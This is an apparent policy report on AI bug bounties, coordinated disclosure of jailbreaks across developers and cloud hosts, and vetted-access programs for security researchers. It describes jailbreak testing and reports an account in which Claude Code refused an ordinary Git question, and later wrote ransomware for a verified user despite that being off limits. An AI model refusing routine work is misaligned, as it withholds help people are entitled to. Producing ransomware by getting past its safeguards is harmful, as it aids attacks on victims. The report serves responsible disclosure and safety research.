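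After Claude Fable 5 returned in July 2026, Anthropic launched a HackerOne program where security researchers can report jailbreaks that bypass the model's cybersecurity safeguards.

Google's new AI bug bounty program pays up to $30,000, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that Google had already paid more than $430,000 for AI-related flaws. The new program excludes prompt injection, jailbreaks and alignment problems.

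Payments in Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* start at $250. Harmful content doesn't usually qualify for a payment, but researchers can report it under the label "AI derived harm". For example, Microsoft will investigate an answer about making a biological weapon if it contains information that isn't readily available to the public.

Amazon's Nova program covers jailbreaks with security consequences and ways Nova might help someone cause harm. According to Amazon, researchers without an invitation can use its public bounty for AI applications. AWS sells Nova through Bedrock, but the Nova program does not obviously permit researchers to test Claude there.

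#### Testing through an intermediary

These scopes fit a company's own products better than a model of its that someone else sells. Anthropic's research guidelines refer to testing "Anthropic's systems", which fits its own API better than a copy of Claude that AWS runs. Google has a separate bounty for Google Cloud products, so a flaw in how its Agent Platform protects customers' data probably belongs in that program.

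OpenAI comes closest to addressing the problem directly. Its Safety Bug Bounty covers some tests of agents that connect to outside services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for such connections. Those tests must comply with the outside companies' terms, so OpenAI does not claim to give permission on their behalf.

#### Secrecy and account bans

Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish, but participants in its open bounty may not tell anyone else that a vulnerability exists until Anthropic gives written permission. Anthropic promises to acknowledge a report within three business days but sets no deadline for deciding on permission. Members of OpenAI's biology program must sign a non-disclosure agreement.

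Anthropic's bounty policy and OpenAI's two 2026 announcements contain no promise to keep a tester's account open. The safe harbor in Anthropic's open bounty covers only legal action. Researchers testing under that policy must register with a HackerOne email address and add their HackerOne username to each request. This should help Anthropic's staff recognize them, but on Bedrock researchers use an AWS account, and AWS's abuse team may never see the username. Microsoft similarly asks bounty hunters to put "MSOBB" in their account names where possible.

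### Who owns the flaw

In disclosure, the owner of a flaw is anyone who could fix it, so a single jailbreak can have two owners. If a jailbreak gets Claude to give harmful instructions on Bedrock, Anthropic's training failed to make the model refuse and AWS's checks failed to block the reply. Either company could stop the same prompt from working again.

The researcher can narrow this down by comparing channels, with permission for each.

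| What the researcher finds | Who can probably fix it |
|---|---|
| The jailbreak works on the developer's own service and at every host | The developer |
| It works on a cloud platform but not on the developer's service | The platform, or the developer if it supplied a different version |
| It works at only one host of a downloadable model | That host |
| A reply contains another customer's conversation | The router or the host, depending on which one mixed up the requests |

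The last kind of flaw puts other people's data at risk, so it is urgent even if the model behaves perfectly. The researcher should stop testing and notify both the router and the host, since an outsider usually can't tell which company made the mistake.

An unauthorized reseller may serve a different model from the one it advertises, so the researcher should reproduce the weakness on an authorized service before reporting it to the developer.

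*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and drew on consultations with 49 experts. Developers said that fixing a problem requires knowing the model, the version, the user's location and how the user reached the model, but most forms collected only the model's name or left the other details to an open text box. A researcher who used an intermediary should therefore add the host, the router, the time of the request and any filter settings, even if the form doesn't ask for them.

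Companies sometimes refer researchers to each other. Microsoft wants flaws in OpenAI's models reported to OpenAI, even if they were found through Copilot. But OpenAI's open bounty excludes ordinary jailbreaks. Researchers can still report these through OpenAI's form for harmful content, though neither company has to pay for the report.

Microsoft takes more responsibility for conventional security flaws. According to ITPro's *The Microsoft bug bounty program just got a big update*, it now pays for critical flaws affecting its online services even if the faulty code belongs to a third party. This rule makes sense for intermediaries because the customer is exposed no matter who wrote the code.

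### One weakness in three developers' models

Suppose a researcher has permission to test Claude, GPT and Gemini through OpenRouter, and sends each model's requests only to its developer's own service. One way of phrasing a request gets past the safeguards of all three models. It works in 300 of 500 attempts on Claude, 240 on GPT and 190 on Gemini.

The researcher should tell all three developers on the same day, because each can fix only its own model. Telling them one after another would leave the last developer's users unprotected for longer and give the first a commercial advantage. Each report should contain the method, the results for that developer's model, and a proposed publication date, such as 90 days after the report.

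Each report should be tailored to the company receiving it. Anthropic's bounty policy lets researchers report similar flaws to other companies but bars them from telling a third party about a vulnerability in Anthropic's systems. The policy may not apply to jailbreaks, which the bounty excludes, but the cautious approach is still to tell OpenAI about GPT and Google about Gemini, and to ask Anthropic before telling either of them about Claude.

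OpenRouter approved the testing, but it doesn't need the working prompt on the first day. It can't retrain the models, and every extra recipient makes a leak more likely. It does need the prompt that early if the weakness depends on how OpenRouter handles requests, or if the developers want it to block the prompt while they work on a fix.

If a developer doesn't reply, the researcher can ask a neutral coordinator for help. The best known is the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which takes reports about any company's systems. Anthropic might also count a coordinator as a third party, so it makes sense to mention in the first report that one may get involved.

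Now suppose the three developers work at different speeds.

| Day | What happens | What the researcher does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | All three developers receive a report | Proposes day 90 for publication |
| 10 | OpenAI fixes GPT | Checks the fix and asks OpenAI to keep the method private |
| 40 | Anthropic fixes Claude | Checks the fix |
| 85 | Google fixes Gemini | Checks the fix and confirms the date with all three |
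| 90 | Everyone may publish | Publishes the results |

OpenAI should install its fix on day 10, since waiting would leave its own users exposed for no benefit. But if it also published the method that day, Claude would be open to a publicly known attack for 30 days and Gemini for 75. OpenAI can avoid this by changing its safeguards without explaining why. That is easier for a hosted model than for open-source software, where anyone can read the corrected code and work out what was wrong.

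A fix on OpenAI's own service may not reach every copy of the model. A GPT model on Azure has Microsoft's filters and may use a different version of the weights, so a researcher who reports a flaw to OpenAI should ask whether Microsoft needs a report too.

The plan may fail if the researcher found the weakness in an invitation-only program. OpenAI's announcement of its biology bounty doesn't specify whether the NDA allows participants to warn other developers. If the NDA doesn't, Anthropic and Google might not hear about a weakness that also affects their models. Applicants should ask for a written exception before signing, because one will be harder to negotiate after they find something valuable.

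A report may also have consequences that neither the researcher nor the developer chose. Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* covers research that the US government responded to, apparently by suspending Fable 5 in June 2026. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who has advised the government on export controls, thought officials had misread the paper. Amazon did not confirm that it had tested jailbreaks, but acknowledged it regularly advises the government on cybersecurity. A cloud platform that finds a flaw in another company's model may therefore have to decide whether to tell officials as well as the developer.

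### The 2025 proposals and what followed

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Longpre and 33 co-authors, proposed changes that would make the three-developer case much easier. Researchers would follow agreed rules for testing and use a standard report. Developers would run disclosure programs that accepted reports of more than security flaws and protected the people who filed them. A shared coordination center would send each report to everyone affected.

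*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) describes how such a center could work. Companies and agencies would subscribe to tags, so Meta would receive every report tagged "Llama 3.3" and a government agency could follow reports about cybersecurity. The same system could help intermediaries. If AWS subscribed to a tag for Claude on Bedrock, a researcher would not have to work out which team at AWS to contact. The center would need to check subscribers carefully, because criminals could use a feed of unfixed jailbreaks.

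FLARE-AI, an open-source reporting tool that Longpre also helped lead, is the most direct attempt to build part of this. It has six required fields, compared with 15 in one existing form the team surveyed. Reporters say early on whether the flaw has already caused harm and whether a malicious person could exploit it, and the tool then shows them only the relevant questions.

The tool produces a report that other software can read. The researcher can download it without sending it to anyone, or choose recipients from dozens of developers, agencies and databases. If the report names a model, the tool suggests who else may need the report. The tool does not accept reports involding child sexual abuse material, because sending the evidence could be illegal. It directs people to the proper authorities instead.

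Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, even when the same flaw could affect both. Eight of the 12 systems they surveyed had some process for coordinating with other organizations, but researchers still often had to fill in several forms to report one flaw. Only three systems allowed anonymous reports.

FLARE-AI's benefits are mostly unproven. Security researchers tried early versions by reporting flaws they had already found, and the team fixed problems such as confusing terms. Several organizations have committed to receiving its reports. But the team has not yet measured whether the tool leads to more reports or faster fixes, and a company can still ignore a well-organized report.

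Progress on the other proposals is uneven. OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty accepts some flaws that aren't security vulnerabilities, a step toward the broad programs the 2025 paper proposed. But it excludes jailbreaks, and OpenAI didn't promise to protect researchers' accounts in the launch announcement.

### Where the comparison with software fails

Software companies have long had to coordinate fixes for flaws they share. Usually, a coordinator tells the affected vendors privately, they agree on a date, and everyone publishes together. Vultron, a protocol from 2022, formalizes this process by tracking the state of each case, such as whether a vendor knows about the flaw and has a fix ready.

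It can be hard to tell whether a flaw in a model is real or whether a fix has worked. A jailbreak may work on one attempt and fail on the next, unlike a conventional bug that lets an attacker in every time. Cattell and Ghosh (2024) argue that problems in machine-learning models have to meet a statistical standard, and that many concern bias or trustworthiness rather than security.

Six successes in 10 attempts are weak evidence that an attack on an agent meets OpenAI's rule, which requires it to work at least half the time. An attack with a true success rate of 40% would still succeed in 6 or more of 10 attempts about 17% of the time. Sixty successes in 100 would be much more convincing, because a 40% attack would almost never do that well.

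The same uncertainty affects the fix. Suppose a developer updates its safeguards and the success rate falls from 60% to 6%. If attempts are independent, an attacker who tries 20 times still has a

$$1 - 0.94^{20} \approx 71\%$$

chance of succeeding at least once. The developer has made the attack slower and easier to detect, but it has not closed the hole in the way a software patch would. The parties should agree in advance on what counts as fixed, such as a success rate below 1% on a set of prompts that the developer hasn't seen.

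A stricter filter can also block harmless requests. Anthropic set Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers to block more borderline requests than those on earlier models, accepting that they would refuse some legitimate users. A developer might reasonably decide that stopping one more jailbreak isn't worth refusing thousands of ordinary programmers, in which case the researcher may be waiting for a fix that never comes.

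A developer that hosts its own model can change a safeguard for all its direct customers at once, while a software vendor often has to wait for customers to install a patch. Developers can't change copies of a downloadable model that other people already have, so a flaw in Llama may need a separate response from every company that hosts it.

Precedents from software disclosure are more useful for deciding whom to tell and when than for deciding when the problem is resolved. A fixed publication date works better than waiting for a complete fix, though the researcher may have to leave out the prompt that triggers the flaw.

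### Whether bounties buy silence

Critics of bounties worry that companies pay researchers to keep quiet about embarrassing failures. The concern is strongest for invitation-only programs with NDAs. Refusing the money may not help, because a researcher who turns down the NDA also loses permission to test. If the program is the only authorized way to try universal jailbreaks, the company can decide who looks for them and whether the public hears about them.

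Companies reply that a delay protects users. This is often true of a working attack method, because anyone can copy it once it is public. Longpre and colleagues also note that people post many jailbreaks on social media, sometimes irresponsibly, so flaws that aren't reported confidentially don't always appear in careful academic papers.

A calculation with invented numbers shows when publishing early might help. Suppose attackers who already know a jailbreak use it once a day, and the company would fix it on day 90 if nobody applied pressure. That makes 90 attacks. If the researcher publishes the method on day 30, use rises to five attacks a day, but the company hurries and fixes it $x$ days later. Publishing leads to fewer attacks only if

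$$30 + 5x < 90,$$

so the fix has to arrive within 12 days. If it takes 20 days, publishing causes 40 more attacks than silence would have.

The result changes if the company would never have acted without pressure. Under secrecy, one attack a day would then continue indefinitely, so publishing eventually prevents more attacks than it causes, even if the fix is slow. If no fix is possible, publishing the method adds four attacks a day, unless the warning helps people protect themselves. Secrecy is therefore easiest to justify when the company is working on a fix, or when nobody can make one and the method is dangerous.

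Neither case justifies hiding that a safeguard failed, because a researcher can publish the success rate without the prompt. Customers can then decide whether to rely on the model, and the company faces some pressure to act. Anthropic's rule forbids revealing even the existence of a vulnerability without written confirmation. Because the rule has no time limit, it goes further than user safety normally requires.

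A related problem is that Anthropic's draft scale for rating cybersecurity jailbreaks can give a jailbreak a lower severity rating because the researcher who found it kept it confidential. One of the scale's four measures is how easily an attacker could discover the method. A public jailbreak gets the full score on this measure, while one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential gets zero. This is a reasonable way to measure immediate danger, and Anthropic can partly correct for the problem by raising the final rating if no fix is likely soon.

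Paid programs sometimes make failures public. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reported that 339 people took part in one challenge and that four teams shared $55,000. One team passed every level with a universal jailbreak, so the public learned that Anthropic's safeguard could fail. Anthropic paid about 18 cents in rewards for each of the more than 300,000 test conversations it received.

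Conflict over publication is still common even in ordinary software security. In 2026 a researcher using the name Nightmare Eclipse published flaws in Microsoft's products, and Microsoft responded with a statement that mentioned its Digital Crimes Unit. According to VPNCentral's *Microsoft Says It Won’t Pursue Security Researchers After Nightmare-Eclipse Backlash*, other researchers accepted that publishing attack code for an unfixed flaw is risky, but found Microsoft's wording threatening. Microsoft then clarified that it would not pursue good-faith researchers and would accept reports regardless of past disputes. The Record reported that some researchers had meanwhile given Nightmare Eclipse more vulnerabilities, so the apparent threat may have made coordinated disclosure less attractive.

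A bounty could protect users without silencing participants indefinitely if its nondisclosure agreement covered only the working method, expired on a fixed date unless the danger remained, and let participants warn other affected developers. Under those terms, OpenAI could still keep a biology jailbreak away from criminals, but it could not stop a participant from warning Anthropic that the same prompt works on Claude.

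## Programs that grant access in advance

Researchers who get permission before testing a model avoid many disputes over bans, lawsuits and publication. Several companies accept applications for advance permission, but they don't all grant the same thing. A program may let researchers attack a model's safeguards. It may let security testers use the model to attack something else, such as a hospital's website, with the hospital's consent. It may also provide free credits or, rarely, a version of the model that the public can't get.

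### Three grants that look alike

Anthropic's Red Team Access is for security teams that use Claude to break into computer systems with the owners' permission. OpenAI's Daybreak Red serves a similar purpose. The programs' names can be misleading, since "Red Team Access" sounds like permission to jailbreak Claude.

| Grant | What it allows | Example | What it leaves forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission to probe | Sending 500 jailbreak prompts to a model | OpenRouter's approval for red teaming | Attacking other people's systems |
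| Use of the model as a security tool | Having Claude write code that attacks a hospital's server, with the hospital's consent | Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program | Jailbreaking Claude |
| Research access | Using a model free of charge | OpenAI's Researcher Access Program | Anything the usage policy forbids |

Under Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, special access to Claude does not by itself allow a security tester to jailbreak it. The current version took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*. It forbids Anthropic's direct customers and people who reach Claude through cloud platforms or authorized resellers to intentionally bypass Claude's guardrails, for example by jailbreaking, "without prior authorization from Anthropic". A jailbreak study on Bedrock therefore needs Anthropic's consent, but the clause gives no form, contact or deadline for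 getting it.

The policy directs security professionals to the Cyber Verification Program. However, according to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, membership changes only the safeguards on cybersecurity work, and the usage policy "still applies in full", so members are still subject to the ban on jailbreaking.

The usage policy's exception for security research authorized by a system's owner is in its rules on breaking into computers. The ban on jailbreaking is in a separate set of rules on abuse of Anthropic's platform, so the exception doesn't seem to cover it. Even if it did, a researcher would need authorization from the system's owner, which here would be Anthropic or AWS. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* invites people to look for security flaws in Anthropic's systems but excludes adversarial testing of its models.

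Keeping the grants apart also helps researchers get accurate results, because a verified account loosens some of Claude's safeguards. Jailbreaks tested on such an account may succeed more often than they would for an ordinary customer. Verification better suits a researcher measuring how well Claude can find flaws in software, because the normal safeguards might block the work and make the model look less capable than it is.

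### OpenRouter's approval for red teaming

OpenRouter publishes the clearest process for getting permission to probe models. Its customers must get approval before red-teaming any model on the platform, because most developers' and hosts' terms don't support red-teaming. The rule covers jailbreaking, prompt injection and any other attempt to make a model break its terms of service, which is broad enough to include asking harmful questions plainly and counting the refusals.

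The researcher applies by email and has to supply four things:

- a description of the research
- the models and hosts to be tested
- the types of adversarial techniques
- the expected timeline

OpenRouter generally takes five business days to approve a request and may refuse at its own discretion. Testing without approval can get a researcher banned by a host or from the whole platform.

The application rightly asks researchers to name their techniques and list the hosts they will use. Naming the techniques settles in advance what "red teaming" covers. The list of hosts allows OpenRouter to tell Microsoft, for example, that unusual GPT-4 prompts from the researcher's account are part of a study. A researcher who lists only OpenAI's own service should also restrict requests to it.

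It is less clear whether an approval applies outside OpenRouter. By "coordinate with providers", the company may mean getting each host's consent or only notifying the hosts, which wouldn't amount to their permission. The published rule also provides no appeal, sets no expiry date and doesn't address publication. An applicant can ask OpenRouter to confirm in writing which hosts and developers have agreed, and until when.

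### What the large cloud platforms offer instead

AWS, Microsoft and Google don't appear to publish a similar application for jailbreak tests of the models they host, though each has something a researcher could mistake for one.

AWS takes requests to hold red team events, but only events that target the customer's own resources. A Bedrock customer who wants to jailbreak Claude would have to ask AWS for an individual exception to its ban on circumventing safeguards.

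Microsoft's testing rules already permit jailbreak attempts on its own AI services, so testers don't have to apply. This is faster than OpenRouter's process but less reassuring, because no one at Microsoft has reviewed the tester's plan or warned the abuse team.

Google's opt-out form covers only the storage of prompts, so Google Cloud's approval would help keep a study confidential but wouldn't give permission for the study itself. Anthropic's commercial terms also govern Claude on Google's platform, so a researcher would need Anthropic's consent even if Google agreed.

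OpenRouter works with dozens of hosts and says most of their terms don't support red teaming, which suggests that smaller hosts seldom have a process for approving it either.

### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic runs classifiers that block some cybersecurity requests as they arrive. Its *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* divides the blocked work into two kinds. Some of it is almost always malicious, such as writing ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The rest is "dual use", meaning that attackers and defenders both do it. For example, a defender may need to write code that exploits a known flaw to prove that the flaw is real. The Cyber Verification Program loosens the blocks on dual-use work for people whose identity and purpose Anthropic has checked.

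As of December 2026 the program has three tiers.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical work | Analyzing malware, responding to break-ins, confirming flaws | Authorized penetration testing, writing exploits | Authorized attacks on systems such as power grids |
| Who can apply | Organizations and individuals | Organizations | Organizations |
| Most users allowed | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
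| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but currently longer | None |

All three tiers include Claude Mythos 5.2, the newest Mythos model, so individuals get the same models as a bank's security team, but with more safeguards left on.

An individual has to describe their security work and show a government photo ID, and may have to take a live selfie. Organizations that want Red Team Access must meet more requirements. An in-house team must prove that its employer has a serious security program, for example with a current certificate or a paid bug bounty that has run for at least a year. The team must also confirm that someone with authority over the target approves every test in advance, and provide evidence of skill, such as professional certifications or a redacted report from an earlier test.

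Security firms can qualify for Red Team Access with a single recognized credential, such as a recent public credit for finding a software flaw. A small firm without one needs four things: a business registration at least a year old, public information about its testing services, two certified testers, and proof of recent work. Someone without a company can't apply, even with a longer record of discoveries than the testers at a firm that qualifies. Anthropic presumably finds a company easier to verify and hold responsible, but requiring one is a poor way to measure skill.

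For Specialized Access, Anthropic reviews every application together with the US government.

By default, approval covers work on the applicant's own code and systems, plus independent bug bounty research. A firm that wants to use its access for clients needs separate approval for each service. Some activities are forbidden in every tier, including attacks that destroy data on a large scale or knock a service offline. Anthropic requires data retention for everyone in the program, except organizations that already have an exemption for its Fable or Mythos models. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days.

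According to the October edition of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, Anthropic might refuse an organization because of its main business, because Anthropic can't confirm who the organization is, or because someone could compel the organization to hand over its access. Anthropic is also more cautious about organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers.

An early member's experience gives some reason to doubt how much the checks achieve. Helton (2026), in *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, describes asking Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, about new settings in Git, a common tool for managing code. Claude Code refused and referred Helton to the access program. Anthropic approved Helton's application a few days later but warned that ransomware was still off limits. When Helton tested this, Claude wrote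 ransomware anyway. This was one person's informal test in April, before the tiers existed, so it doesn't show how the program works now. It also illustrates how easily a member can move from using a model to testing it, because checking whether Claude still refuses to write ransomware is a safeguard test, which membership doesn't authorize.

### Verification on the cloud platforms

In July 2026 the program had a single level. Customers of Microsoft Foundry could apply, but customers of Bedrock and Google's platform could not. In August 2026 Google's documentation described a setting for the program but also said that Google Cloud did not support it.

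| Channel | July 2026 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own API | Available | All tiers |
| Microsoft Foundry | Available | All tiers |
| Google's Agent Platform | Not available | All tiers, with data sharing |
| Amazon Bedrock | Not available | All tiers, but only for customers with special data arrangements |
| Other companies' apps built on Claude | On some apps | Defense and Red Team Access, on some apps |

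Google's platform had joined by October. Customers have to accept Google's safety addendum for each project and turn on data sharing with Anthropic for each model and region. A researcher who chose Google to keep prompts away from Anthropic would lose that benefit by joining.

Access through Bedrock is harder to get. Anthropic ties it to Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, under which customers store the monitored prompts themselves. Until that is generally available, a Bedrock customer needs an exemption from data retention. Anthropic says this is because Bedrock doesn't yet support human review of automated safety flags, which the program normally requires. That seems inconsistent with AWS's statement that its employees may review traffic to the Fable models. Both could be true if AWS reviews only Fable traffic, because the verification program covers Mythos, Opus and Sonnet instead.

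Anthropic makes the decision on every cloud platform. The customer opens a free Anthropic account, links it to an AWS account, Google project or Azure subscription, and completes a setup step to prove they control the cloud account. Anthropic can then recognize a verified customer on another company's service.

One obstacle to a register of safeguard researchers was that a developer couldn't match a registered person to prompts that arrived through an intermediary. Anthropic's linked accounts show that a developer and a large platform can solve that problem. The problem would be harder to solve for a router, because its customers' prompts share one account, but apps built on Claude can already give their users a link to enroll.

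### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI introduced its equivalent, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026. Two months later it was expanding the program to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*. The program is now part of Daybreak, OpenAI's set of cybersecurity products, and has two tiers, Blue and Red. Individuals aged 18 or over can apply for Blue. Only organizations can apply for Red, though OpenAI says a few individuals may have Red access as an exception.

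OpenAI's lower tier, Blue, gives individuals less than Anthropic's lower tier does. Blue reduces refusals on GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6 Sol. On the newer GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2, people with individual Blue approval get the same safeguards as everyone else. Models built for cybersecurity, such as GPT-5.6 Cyber, require Red.

Both tiers are for work on systems that the customer owns or has explicit permission to test. That excludes OpenAI's own safeguards unless OpenAI has separately agreed. Members may not resell their access, build it into a product or pass it on through a proxy, so a router with Red approval could not offer that access to its users.

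#### The uncapped indemnity

Organizations that join accept an addendum to their contract that requires them to cover third-party claims against OpenAI if the claims arise because someone used their approved credentials in breach of the addendum. The main contract's limits on their liability do not apply.

Suppose a university joins the program, and a student gives an approved API key to a friend, who uses it to break into a clinic. If the clinic sues OpenAI and wins $300,000, the university would owe that amount plus the cost of OpenAI's defense, even if it had spent only $500 on the models.

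Anthropic's uncapped indemnity can apply even to customers who follow the rules. OpenAI's addendum makes customers liable only for violations, so it poses less risk to a careful customer. But it appears to remove the liability cap for any breach of its terms, not only for claims by outsiders, so OpenAI might also recover its own losses in full. Public bodies that can't legally accept an indemnity, possibly including some US state universities, are exempt.

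Giving a false answer on the application is a material breach, and so is failing to tell OpenAI in writing when an answer goes out of date. A lab that joined to analyze malware should therefore tell OpenAI before it starts penetration testing.

#### Trusted Access on Bedrock

OpenAI was at first wary of offering these models through other companies. In April it warned that customers on third-party platforms might face limits, especially with zero data retention, because OpenAI could see less of who they were and what they were doing.

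By August, AWS (2026) had announced GPT-5.6 Cyber and a Blue version of GPT-5.6 Sol on Bedrock, in one US region, for customers enrolled in OpenAI's program. As with OpenAI's other models on Bedrock, AWS uses software to monitor use, and customers don't have to share data with OpenAI. They can also ask AWS for zero retention. A separate OpenAI contract for Bedrock applies along with the addendum. According to Amazon, customers can ask either OpenAI or their AWS account team how to enroll.

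OpenAI therefore decides who gets access, and AWS monitors how they use it. On the same platform, Anthropic wants human review while OpenAI accepts automated checks, so Bedrock's technology alone doesn't explain why Claude is harder to access there. OpenAI lists only GPT-5.6 models for Daybreak on Bedrock, although its own API offers newer ones. It may be holding those back out of caution, or this may just be the usual delay in bringing models to another company's platform.

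### Free credits for researchers

OpenAI's Researcher Access Program offers up to $1,000 in API credits, which researchers can spend on any public model within a year. OpenAI's topics of interest include how people could misuse its API and what kinds of red teaming would help developers. An applicant could easily take these topics as permission to jailbreak GPT.

Participants in OpenAI's Researcher Access Program remain bound by its usage policies. OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ* tells people who think their research got them banned to file an appeal through the help center. In principle, OpenAI could approve a red-teaming proposal, pay for it, and then suspend the researcher for carrying it out. OpenAI's safe harbor for academic model safety research may reduce the risk of a lawsuit, but it doesn't guarantee that the account will stay open.

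The credits also solve a problem that jailbreak researchers seldom have. At an illustrative price of $10 per million tokens, 500 exchanges of 1,500 tokens each would cost

$$500 \times 1{,}500 \times \frac{\$10}{1{,}000{,}000} = \$7.50.$$

Larger studies cost more, but for this one permission is much scarcer than money.

Only people affiliated with a university, research organization or nonprofit that does research can apply to OpenAI's Researcher Access Program. OpenAI reviews applications in March, June, September and December. The *Researcher Access Program application* says credits arrive four to six weeks after the decision, so someone who applies in early January may not have them until May. OpenAI ties the credits to one account and one institution. The credits pay for OpenAI's own API, so they wouldn't cover GPT on Azure. A researcher who connected their own OpenAI key to OpenRouter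 might be able to use the credits there but would still need OpenRouter's approval for red teaming.

Anthropic has offered free credits to safety researchers for years. In 2024, it asked applicants for their institution, a short research plan, and links to their work (*How can I access the Claude API for alignment research purposes?*). By 2025, the scheme had become the External Researcher Access Program. Anthropic reported that it received thousands of applications a month and that staff assessed them on the first Monday of each month (*What is the External Researcher Access Program?*). In July 2026, Anthropic still listed researcher access programs among its public-benefit work.

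Anthropic's most direct answer about jailbreak research concerns a sister program, AI for Science, which gives up to $20,000 in credits for six months, mainly for biology. On the program's help page, Anthropic says that red-teaming research is crucial to AI safety but that participants are "not exempt from our Usage Policy", so their accounts can still be flagged. Staff take action whenever an organization's prompts reach certain violation thresholds, and an account used only for a jailbreak study would presumably reach them quickly. The program for safety researchers appears to follow the same rule.

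Anthropic's reason for not granting exemptions is that they would make a large free program unsustainable. That is fair for a program with thousands of biologists who will never need an exemption. It is weaker for an AI safety program, where testing safeguards is a normal part of the work and applicants have already sent Anthropic a research plan.

Neither company's credits include access to unreleased models. Anthropic gives that access only to a very small number of partners who test models before release. Even members of its Fellows Program, whom Anthropic funds and mentors for four months of safety research, mainly use public APIs and open models.

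OpenAI made a larger offer in July 2026, with the same gap. Axios' *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access* (2026) reported that the company designed it for mathematics and the sciences, not for people who study AI itself. Those researchers had asked for model weights and training data, which they say they need for independent, reproducible evaluations. OpenAI and Anthropic say that restricting access to weights helps prevent misuse.

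### What government institutes can test

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), both government bodies, get far more access. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how they tested its constitutional classifiers, the filters it uses to catch jailbreaks, before and after release. Anthropic gave them versions of its models that ranged from fully protected to unprotected, along with the classifiers' scores, descriptions of how the safeguards worked, and a record of known weaknesses.

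The scores help because a tester on the public API usually learns only that an attempt failed. A score shows how close the attempt came to succeeding, so the tester can improve the next one. An unprotected model shows what the safeguards block. If that model can't give useful instructions for making a weapon, getting past the classifier matters less.

One jailbreak that the institutes found through this access led Anthropic to redesign part of its safeguards instead of just blocking that attack. Anthropic reported this itself and wants to promote the partnership, but it describes specific changes and admits to serious weaknesses.

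OpenAI has a similar relationship with both institutes. Its *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) reports that the company gave them GPT-5.4-Cyber to evaluate the model's abilities and safeguards.

Anthropic gives eligible outside evaluators API access with zero data retention, whereas individuals in the Cyber Verification Program have to let Anthropic keep their prompts. The institutes get access through voluntary agreements with the developers. An agreement with Anthropic wouldn't by itself give them permission to attack the filters that AWS puts around Claude on Bedrock.

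### Whether companies should choose their testers

Critics object that the companies decide who may study them, and Longpre and colleagues argued for a safe harbor partly for this reason. Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) examined six developers and found their voluntary efforts uneven and often insufficient. It proposed an access program with an independent mediator.

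The programs of 2026 address part of this complaint. Anthropic now publishes its tiers, much of the evidence it wants and its target times, so an applicant no longer needs a contact inside the company. But these changes mostly help cybersecurity professionals. A researcher who wants to measure whether Claude gives racist advice under pressure still has no application form to fill in.

The security requirements are also harder for individuals to meet than for companies. From 15 December 2026, Defense Access will require a phishing-resistant login method and will no longer accept long-lived API keys. A company's IT department can set this up once for everyone, but a person working alone has to learn how to do it and still can't apply for the next tier.

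Companies can also withdraw access after granting it. Anthropic may narrow or end a member's access at its "sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. OpenAI's addendum lets it suspend a customer without a refund, even if there was no violation, whenever it considers this necessary to protect its services or "its business". On a broad reading, that could allow a suspension over an embarrassing paper, though there is no sign that OpenAI reads it that way. Companies do need to be able to cut off access quickly, for example if someone steals a verified account, but they could still be required to give the researcher a reason and a chance to appeal afterwards.

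The companies mainly reply that they can't loosen safeguards for people they don't know. OpenAI argues that the risk depends on the user as well as the model, since the same request can come from a defender or an attacker. Helton compares verification to the rules that require banks to identify their customers, learn what normal activity looks like, and examine risky customers more closely. Nobody expects a bank to open an anonymous account for someone who plans to move large sums, and similar care seems warranted with a model that writes working exploits.

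This is a good argument for vetting people who want to use Claude to attack other systems. It is much weaker for people who want to test Claude's safeguards, because they need the same product everyone else has, not one with looser safeguards. Any paying customer can already send Claude 500 published jailbreak prompts, and permission only stops the company from punishing testers for doing so.

Some vetting would still make sense, since an attacker with that protection could keep trying until something worked. But the check could be lighter than the one for Red Team Access. OpenRouter already asks about models, hosts, techniques and timing, and Anthropic aims to decide on an individual's application for Defense Access within two days. A program for safeguard testers could combine OpenRouter's questions with Anthropic's two-day target. It would need staff who could read a research plan and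 recognize when a tester's prompts no longer matched it, and they would probably be the largest expense.

### One application on each route

Suppose a researcher with no employer or university wants to send 500 published jailbreak prompts to Claude and GPT and publish the success rates. The researcher also maintains free booking software for small clinics and wants to use the models to look for flaws in it. They have paid accounts with Anthropic, OpenAI and the main intermediaries, and are willing to show a passport.

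| Route | What the researcher can ask for | Likely result | Does it permit the jailbreak test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter | Approval for red teaming | An answer in about five business days | On OpenRouter's side; hosts and developers may still need to agree |
| Anthropic directly | Authorization under the usage policy | Unknown, as there is no published process | Yes for Claude on Anthropic's API, if Anthropic agrees |
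| Cyber Verification Program | Defense Access | A decision in about two days | No |
| OpenAI's Trusted Access | Daybreak Blue | A review with no published deadline | No |
| OpenAI's research credits | Up to $1,000 | Refusal, for lack of an affiliation | No |
| Anthropic's research credits | Free credits | Uncertain without an institution | No |
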